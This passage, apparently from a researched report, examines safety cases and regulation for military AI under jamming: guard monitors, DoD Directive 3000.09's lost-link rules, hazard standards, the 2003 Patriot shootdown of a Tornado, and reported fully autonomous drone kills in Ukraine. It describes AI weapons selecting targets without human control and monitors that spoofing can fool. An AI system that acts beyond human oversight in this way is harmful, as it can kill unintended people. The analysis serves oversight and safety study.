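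A vague defeater is of little use. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard card that records what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it. A card for the snow would identify the navigation sub-claim and the hidden assumption that the ground looks like the stored images. It would also state how much snow interferes with navigation and what risk remains when the snow is patchy.

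Their sample card, for a small drone that must avoid other aircraft, shows how this can expose a weak argument. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable, but if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can reinforce a shared error. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a team can fill its cards with trivial doubts to make a weak case look rigorous. The Nimrod review had found a similar attitude to paperwork 17 years earlier.

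Bloomfield and colleagues suggest three types of guard that could address some of the doubts about the landing camera. An environmental guard checks whether conditions suit the AI, for example by using a light sensor to detect dusk. A health guard makes small changes to the picture and checks whether the classifier's answer changes, since an answer that changes easily deserves little trust. A behaviour guard rejects implausible results, such as a person who appears and disappears from one frame to the next. If any guard detects a problem, conventional software sends the drone to another field.

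The guards have their own defeaters, much like those of the F-16's monitor. Oversensitive guards may reject one field after another until the battery runs out, and a false satellite position can mislead both a guard and the AI at once. Bloomfield and colleagues list both problems, as well as a missing or unsuitable model of the attacker, which they leave outside the scope of their templates. The templates therefore help little with the table's third column, the one most likely to change in a war.

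The assumptions in that column can also suddenly become false. If the enemy captures a drone, for example, the assumption behind the fourth sub-claim no longer holds for the whole fleet. The duty holder would then have to narrow the claim, perhaps to fields that friendly troops are guarding, or suspend flights until the developers have replaced the classifier. This works only if the people who learn of the capture know that it affects a safety case.

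### Widening the envelope at sea

A ship that loses its communications link can stop, which an aircraft usually cannot. But a stationary ship in a busy channel may cause a collision, and in wartime an enemy can board it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships that deals with part of this problem. The drafts require designers to prepare *fallback states*, which a ship can enter when it can no longer stay within its approved limits. Depending on the waters, a ship might anchor, hold its position or head for a sheltered area.

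The IMO was due to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026, and Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory one by 2032. Neither version is meant to bind navies. The mandatory code is to take effect through SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, which exempts warships. The Royal Navy can still use the idea of a fallback state, but it has to decide for itself which states remain safe when someone is trying to capture the ship.

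The Defence Maritime Regulator's guide to autonomous vessels defines six levels of control, from 0 (fully crewed) to 5 (fully autonomous). Barker and colleagues at a safety consultancy, one of whom used to head the British regulator, propose moving a vessel up these levels in steps, an approach they call "crawl, walk, run". An uncrewed patrol boat might start in a sheltered bay by day, with an operator in control and a safety boat nearby. As evidence accumulated, its owners would relax these limits and let it make more decisions itself.

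The steps also depend on the type of AI. Barker and colleagues use an international classification with three classes, based on how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing safety standards are enough for Class 1, such as a system of fixed rules. Class 2 needs extra methods, as with a camera that recognises other ships, with radar as a backup. For Class 3, such as software that keeps learning at sea, no known method is sufficient. Barker and colleagues would bring Class 3 systems down a class by limiting that learning, having simpler equipment check the decisions, or making the vessel shut down or drop to a lower level of control when something goes wrong.

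Dropping to a lower level of control can mean bringing back a human supervisor, which is impossible while the enemy is jamming the link. If a boat has always had a supervisor to fall back on in trials, it has not been shown to work without one. The trials should therefore also cut the link for progressively longer periods, which could be one minute, then ten, then an hour. Three hundred one-minute cuts without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for cuts of that length, but would be weak evidence about longer ones. A boat's inertial drift, for instance, is about 100 times greater after ten minutes than after one.

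Even if the trials are gradual, going from a friendly jammer to a real enemy is a large step. A navy could reduce it by first sending boats to areas where it expects jamming but no boarding parties, and keeping them away from merchant traffic. Those patrols would still be weak evidence of how the boats would perform against an enemy who had been saving a new method of attack.

### Where civil aviation guidance stops

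The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written some of the most detailed guidance on machine learning in aviation. Developers have to describe the intended use, assess what could go wrong, and show that their data and training were adequate. They also have to consider whether people can understand the AI's output, and reduce any risk that remains. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal rules that build on this work.

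EASA sorts AI into three levels. At Level 1 it assists a human, at Level 2 it works in a team with a human who stays in charge, and at Level 3 it acts largely or entirely by itself. The guidance that the Military Aviation Authority recommends covers only Levels 1 and 2. If the patrol drone's camera highlights clear fields on a screen for the operator, it belongs at Level 1. Once the link drops and the drone acts on the camera's output alone, the same software is operating at Level 3. Jamming during a flight can therefore move a system beyond the guidance its developers followed, even though its code hasn't changed.

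European Union aviation law excludes military aircraft. EASA expects developers to consider security threats such as tampered training data, but its guidance doesn't explain how to argue that a system is safe against an army that can jam it, deceive its cameras and take captured aircraft apart. An applicant who followed all of the guidance would still have to deal with the military delta.

Civil guidance also has little to say about missions that fail if the system stops. If an AI landing aid fails on an airliner, the crew can usually abandon the approach or divert to another airport. A drone protecting a convoy has no such easy alternative. Sofia and colleagues address this in their August 2026 paper on adapting civil research for defence. They want systems to have a fallback for any gap in human control. The fallback should be limited and cautious by default, and it should return control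 as soon as the link or the system's confidence recovers. This suits the landing aid better than the drone, because it is unclear whether a cautious drone should stay with the convoy or leave it.

Returning control immediately is also risky. The first signal after jamming might be forged, and even a genuine one can arrive while the software is between two modes, as may have happened to the Fire Scout. A safer rule would require several authenticated messages and a stable flight path before the drone accepts new orders. The team would have to test this transition as thoroughly as the loss of the link.

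*Search-based testing*, a civil method that could transfer well, uses a program to look for dangerous situations in a simulator instead of testing scenarios at random. The program runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those that came closest to an accident, varies them and runs them again. Sofia and colleagues suggest applying this method to jamming and spoofing. They cite OpenSBT, a tool their own institute maintains, which researchers have used to test automatic emergency braking in cars.

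For the patrol drone, the score could be the distance between the landing spot and the nearest person. Twenty possible jammer positions, 60 starting times, ten power levels and 12 wind conditions give 144,000 combinations, and the search would concentrate on the worst of them, much as an enemy would. It could find a bad stretch of the route before the enemy does. But a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't sample situations in the proportions in which they occur. It also can't try a tactic that nobody put into the simulator.

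## The United States directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The main American policy on autonomous weapons addresses the danger that a weapon attacks something its commanders never meant to hit. This is a narrower concern than that of the British safety rules, which apply to any military equipment that could kill someone by accident. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

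The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people, including American officers, believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an Army colonel who made this claim in 2021, when he was in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons. In June 2026 a Pentagon official made much the same claim to the news site NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the directive did require approval for every attack, a jammed weapon could attack only what a human had already approved, and most of the difficulties below would disappear.

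The directive applies from design through to use in combat, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It exempts mines, which have the oldest legal duty to become harmless on their own. It also exempts unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, cyber weapons and all unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed drone that flies the wrong way after losing its link.

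### Three officials, twice

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design limits each engagement in time and area, that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that the test plans include possible enemy action. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the tests must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where forces use the weapon.

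In the directive, "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a programme can't avoid the second review by calling a deployment a demonstration.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

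Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews and go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises and the weapon selects only objects as targets;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels under the same two conditions;
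- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

No public example shows how the reviewers treat a lost link. Before the 2023 rewrite, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the rewrite, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review.

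### What the directive requires when the link drops

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

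This clause is stricter than the one it replaced. In 2012 the department limited only the time and required the weapon to "seek" operator input. A developer might have argued that a weapon complied if it sent a request, received no reply and continued. The new wording, "obtain", rules out that argument. The new clause also limits the area, which matters because a moving weapon can cover a lot of ground within a time limit.

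However, the clause applies only to a weapon that can't finish within its limits. If a munition is approved to select its own targets for 30 minutes within a set area, and an enemy jams it after five, it may keep selecting targets for the other 25. Terminating an engagement also doesn't guarantee a safe state. A drone can hold its fire, as the clause requires, and then crash into a village with its warhead armed. False satellite signals could also make a weapon attack outside its permitted area while its software registers full compliance.

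The 2012 directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence, and mentions jamming and degraded communications only in the glossary, in a list of things that can cause a failure. The department's 2021 safety guide still recommends the old rule, but a guide doesn't bind a programme in the way a directive does.

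Part of the rule survives in the definitions. If a drone's makers *intend* it to choose new targets after it loses its link, it counts as autonomous and needs the senior reviews. Such a drone also needed them under the 2012 version, because it fell outside the exempt class. Neither version of the directive bans it outright.

The current text gives assessors less to rely on when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Suppose a software fault makes a semi-autonomous drone treat silence from its operator as permission to attack the next truck it detects. Because nobody intended this behaviour, the drone is still classed as semi-autonomous and does not go through the senior reviews. Under the 2012 text, an assessor could have pointed to the sentence that the design breached and insisted on a jamming trial to check for the fault. Today the assessor has to rely on the general duty to minimise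 unintended engagements. That duty is broad enough to cover the fault, but a programme manager short of time will find it easier to dispute.

The glossary may be stricter on defensive weapons than it first appears. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the definition of "failure" includes jamming. A gun connected to its operator by cable can meet this requirement. An interceptor drone that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut it off from its operator apparently can't, so it would lose its exemption and need senior review. The department could read the definition more loosely, which a developer trying to avoid delay would prefer.

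### A loitering munition in the flow chart

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Two hypothetical versions share the same airframe, camera and recognition software. The operator of the basic version picks a particular truck on a screen. If the link drops before that, the munition flies to an empty area and disarms. The other version adds a mode in which, if it loses its link, it searches a five-kilometre box for 20 minutes and attacks anything it recognises as a certain model of tank.

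The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review.

| Question | Basic version | With the extra mode |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, semi-autonomous | No |
| Does it defend crewed platforms or bases, under supervision, against objects? | Doesn't arise | No, it attacks |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles, under supervision, against objects? | Doesn't arise | No |
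| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | Doesn't arise | No |
| Result | Ordinary acquisition process | Senior review before development and before fielding |

Under the glossary, an operator can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is only a general class. The developer of the extra mode therefore cannot argue that the operator chose the targets by choosing the model.

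The two versions may differ by a single software setting. A manufacturer could add the extra mode to munitions already in service through an update, which the directive treats as a modification that needs senior review. Commanders are not allowed to make such a change on their own. A certifier should still want evidence that nobody can switch the mode on in the field, because heavy jamming will increase the temptation to do so.

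The basic version also depends on learned software more than its classification suggests. Suppose the operator selects the truck, the link drops, and the truck passes behind some trees for ten seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour it travels about 140 metres in that time, and a similar truck may come out first. The munition's software has to identify which truck the operator selected. The directive allows this because homing in on a selected target is a semi-autonomous function, but the software is the only protection for the other truck's driver, and no senior official has to review it.

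The boundary between the two classes is disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

### An enemy who changes the jamming

Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2023 version added the last five words, which give testers better grounds for rejecting a trial that uses only a token jammer. The services must also make any AI on board resilient to spoofing and adversarial attacks, fit anti-tamper mechanisms, and test the weapon repeatedly against cyber attack. How much of this a weapon needs depends on the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause.

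The directive sets no figures for risk or reliability. It only gives the under secretary for research the task of overseeing minimum thresholds for them. By contrast, the mine protocol and the launch rules both contain failure rates that an outsider can check.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if the countermeasures it is expected to face differ so substantially from those in the earlier review that it falls outside the approved scope. Changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can also make new reviews necessary.

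Read literally, the directive does not require a new review when the enemy brings in a new jammer but the weapon itself is unchanged, even though the old test results may no longer be a good guide to how the weapon will perform. Instead, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for more tests. If engineers rewrite the software to cope with the jammer, however, they have modified the weapon and may need fresh approval, so fixing the weapon can take more paperwork than leaving it vulnerable.

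The directive gives no deadline for a senior review. If an enemy changed its jamming every six weeks, and the two reviews and their tests took 20 weeks, the jamming would have changed three times before officials approved a response to it. The department also requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, but that speed is useful only if the approvals are also quick.

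A programme could avoid most of this by applying at the outset for an approval that covers any loss of the command link and satellite navigation for up to an hour, whatever the cause, on condition that the weapon disarms once it can no longer reliably determine its position. Because the approval would depend on which signals were lost, it would still apply if a new jammer blocked the same ones. It would not cover undetected spoofing or a new kind of decoy. For those threats, the department would still need to test and decide quickly, or require the weapon to fall back to targets a human has already selected.

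### Severity, probability and software

The directive refers programmes to Military Standard 882E, the department's general method for managing hazards, for system safety. Engineers rank each hazard by its severity and its probability over the life of one item. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, permanently and totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. The standard's appendix gives example probabilities, and department rules determine who may accept the resulting risk.

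| Chance of a catastrophic mishap in one item's life | Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

The middle row covers a very wide range of probabilities. If an army owns 10,000 munitions and each mishap kills one person, a mishap chance of 1 in 2,000 per munition means five expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 900,000 means about 0.01, yet both count as serious. The people who accept these risks also work in procurement, although representatives of the users must agree to the high and serious ones. In Britain, the duty holder is a commander who will operate the equipment.

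Failure probabilities for software are hard to estimate, so the standard ranks software by how much control it has. A munition's recognition software falls in the third of five control categories if it proposes a target, the operator has to complete the firing command, and there are other independent safeguards. For a catastrophic hazard, the engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth. If the same software can attack after a lost link and nobody can step in, it belongs in the first category, and the engineers must analyse the code as well.

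Jamming can therefore move software up the scale during a flight, but the extra step helps little with a neural network, because engineers can't work out its behaviour from its code. The standard allows software that a team couldn't analyse fully, but the team must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and the programme must either do the missing work or ask the service's acquisition chief to accept the risk.

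In the Army, the Test and Evaluation Command must issue a *safety release* before soldiers use a system in a trial and a *safety confirmation* before the Army fields it. Both apply to all kinds of equipment, including weapons with AI, but neither provides a new way to verify a learned classifier. They can still set limits. For example, a release could confine the munition to ranges with a working link until it has passed its jamming trials. A retrained model should count as a new configuration and be reviewed again.

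The Army won't have long to work out the details. In guidance dated 1 October 2026, it called for faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous systems that fire on targets, breach obstacles and carry out reconnaissance, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

A department-wide software instruction that took effect in September may help a little. According to MeriTalk's summary, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and datasets they used. The instruction covers AI that writes or tests code, not classifiers that pick targets, but a similar record for a classifier would help an assessor trace what changed between two versions.

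### A new version within 90 days

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

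Two of the memorandum's requirements are hard to apply to a weapon whose communications are jammed. Any AI these agencies adopt must be "controllable", by which the White House means that someone or something can monitor the system's operation and take corrective action. People can't do that once the link is lost, so the new directive will have to settle whether an onboard monitor, like the one on the F-16, is enough. The agencies must also ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Read literally, that requirement would rule out any weapon with a radio.

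In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought it sensible to revise the directive as technology develops. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, considered 90 days enough time to make modest changes to the directive but not to overhaul it.

The department missed the deadline, and no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* relays. It was therefore still unknown whether the old rule on lost communications would return. The same report describes closed talks in Geneva that ended on 4 September, where American and Russian diplomats had several provisions removed from draft international rules on autonomous weapons, including requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably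 and that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The account rests on unnamed participants, and the draft was not binding. It suggests that the US government wants to keep its options open, but negotiators often reject international requirements that their own side follows anyway.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, NOTUS reported in June, but it does not define that judgment. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports would be especially valuable for understanding lost links, because they would provide the first public evidence of how often weapons go wrong without one. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

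### Faster approvals and a smaller test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that war now changes faster than the process that supports it. He sees the value of a system that can adapt as the main lesson from Ukraine, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Slow approval can also lead to deaths. If unknown drones are circling an airfield and the weapon that could stop them is still awaiting approval, the delay puts the people there at risk.

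Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memo's main measures. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials should issue interim approvals while others complete the paperwork. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise compromising public safety.

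Several of these measures are sensible. A second service gains little by repeating a drop test that the first has done properly, and an interim approval with tight limits resembles the stepwise trials that British consultants proposed for ships. But the phrase "material change" creates a difficulty for weapons that face jamming. If the enemy's jamming has changed but the system and its use have not, a service that wants new tests may have to argue for them.

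The incentives also favour approval. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported measures don't require a similar record when an official approves a weapon that later hits the wrong target, though recording both would be fairer.

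Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets the standards for realistic trials and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, describing the functions he was removing as redundant or non-essential. A smaller office can still write good standards, but frequent software updates give it many more retesting decisions to make.

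GAO found related weaknesses in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in operational use, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The answers about monitoring still matter, because the directive relies on monitoring to show when an enemy's new tactics have made old tests obsolete.

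Shanahan, who also favours speed, told Breaking Defense that speed without proper test and evaluation is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

The next changes concern who does the testing. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027. According to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he can delegate his existing powers to the command if Congress doesn't grant it the ones he wants. The Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. The organisation that wants the weapons would then also judge whether they work. The Army will have a similar dual role as customer and regulator for its small reactors. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*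 suggests that Congress may not agree to create the command.

The officials preparing the command want to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems the department buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat exposes systems to an enemy's current jamming, which no test range has. But under the directive, sending even a prototype autonomous weapon into combat counts as fielding, so the senior officials have to approve it before there is evidence from combat.

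Combat also gives a biased record of what happens after a link is lost. Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions, of which 60 hit their targets on camera and 40 stop transmitting. The unit can report a 60 per cent success rate, which may be excellent for its purposes. The certifier also needs to know where the other 40 came down and whether they were still armed, and someone would have to search for them to find out.

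## Weapons that fought without communications, in 2003 and 2026

Investigators did reconstruct one wartime failure almost completely. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. The battery had gone into action without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Its software used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, but its crew, much like a jammed drone, had to identify objects with very little outside help.

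### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a crew launches the missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into how a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at it. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew queried it electronically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

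The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and had spent little training time on false alarms. If the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Switching off the radar would have removed the signal that many missiles of this type follow, but it would also have left the troops behind the battery unprotected.

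Several safeguards should have prevented the launch. The most important was *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded query and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't prevent the launch |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF signal (Mode 4) | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about |
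| Unencrypted IFF signal (Mode 1), used by all coalition aircraft | The battery's equipment didn't have the codes |
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The crew's judgement | They had a minute, little information and training that told them to trust the computer |
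| Return routes and procedures | Planners hadn't allowed for the batteries' positions, and the procedure for a failed transponder worked only if the aircrew knew it had failed |

The safeguards in the table depended on one another, so two unrelated problems, a broken transponder and a late shipment of communications equipment, weakened almost all of them. Without the equipment, the crew lacked the wider picture, and the inquiry thought its absence might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. The classification software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the transponder fault also misled the software, which the crew relied on. If the power supply had failed, the Tornado might not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

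The Patriot system's design also made it more likely to fire on the Tornado when the aircraft's transponder stopped replying. A scattered mine fails more safely, because it can no longer fire once its battery dies.

### An error that may have been one in a million

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. The full report is classified. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and hit at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a US Navy F/A-18C, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April (The Register, 2004).

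The board put much of the blame on the mismatch between a largely automatic system, designed for heavy missile attacks, and a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would show no such error about 95 per cent of the time.

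About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and the board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. By that estimate, the system may have made a fatal error only about once in a million observations. Three airmen died even though that rate would be at the level Bloomfield and Rushby call "assured". If a weapon examines everything in its field of view, its safety case has to state both how many harmless objects the weapon will examine and how often it will misidentify one.

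Three of the published British recommendations dealt with identification: more research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail, a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, and an identification check between every aircraft and a controller after take-off. The inquiry also recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace and sharing its findings with the Americans. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links between air defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

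More operator control probably would not have saved the Tornado unless the operators had also had more information. A human approved the launch, but the crew could not independently check the computer's classification.

### Why jamming puts the software on board

In Ukraine, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and most of them need a continuous link to an operator, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS. A drone that loses that link usually crashes or drifts off course. Remote piloting also takes three to six people to hit one target with one drone.

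Jamming of satellite navigation also encourages militaries to use weapons that can navigate on their own. Ukrainian intelligence officers examined a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. They think Russia chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite signals unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

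Onboard software can take over from the operator in two ways. In *terminal guidance*, a human picks the target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch of the flight. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and loses its link 500 metres from a truck needs about 18 seconds of this guidance. The software may lose the truck or switch to another one, but it has only one object to follow.

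In *target selection*, the software searches an area and chooses what to attack. It has to be right about everything it passes. If it wrongly identifies one harmless object in 1,000 as a target, and passes 200 of them, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. On an empty stretch of front the drone might pass only ten, which lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. The same software can therefore be tolerable in one place and reckless in another, as Patriot was tolerable against a missile barrage.

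Terminal guidance is already common. After 18 months visiting Ukrainian manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, a reporter described drones with some autonomous capability as a routine part of the war, often with a cheap hobbyist computer on board (AI Incident Database). Autonomous target selection is much rarer, and the public evidence for its use against people comes mainly from two reports in the summer of 2026.

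### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist published the first report on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists the article because one of the institute's professors commented in it. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a single test with ten quadcopters supplied by his company. They flew three to five kilometres towards the front over about ten minutes and then entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. His summary, "Everything it sees will be killed", is in the part of the interview that Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces.

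The test was about two years old when it was reported. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom places it during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which would suggest 2023. The test was designed to run without a link, so the enemy had not cut the drones off. It shows that somebody was willing to launch drones without a link, but not how a drone behaves when it unexpectedly loses contact.

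No public physical evidence supports the claim, and there is no video of the attack. Glavcom reported that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, but something else could have killed the soldiers on such a heavily contested part of the front. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, but he also had a reason to keep quiet, because Ukraine's defence ministry does not permit what he described as normal practice. The government has not confirmed the test. An officer from a drone regiment that took no part in it told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

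Even if all ten drones attacked only Russian soldiers, ten successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

The safety of such a test depends much more on the choice of area than on the AI. If everyone in the area is an enemy combatant, the software hardly needs to tell people apart. But civilians often stay behind in front-line towns, and the laws of war also protect medics and soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone without a link can't receive a message that any of them are there. Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't explain how the drones avoided Ukrainian troops, or what they would have done if they had found nothing.

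### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published the other report on 24 August 2026, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes it in detail. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that this drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya, had no human pilot. In their account, operators sent it to the gas station and left its software to pick the exact target there, probably propane tanks.

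Drones of this kind that came down in the city had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have followed a preset route. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also transmit no radio signals, though investigators would expect to find the cable.

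Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that sell for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The modules could have run target recognition, but they could equally well have matched terrain images for navigation.

The best evidence is the software, which Ukrainian experts could examine because the module was unencrypted. They read the stored terrain images and the code, and reported that the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. If they are right, this settles what the drones were built to do. But the experts work for one side in the war, and Meduza mentions no independent examination of the code.

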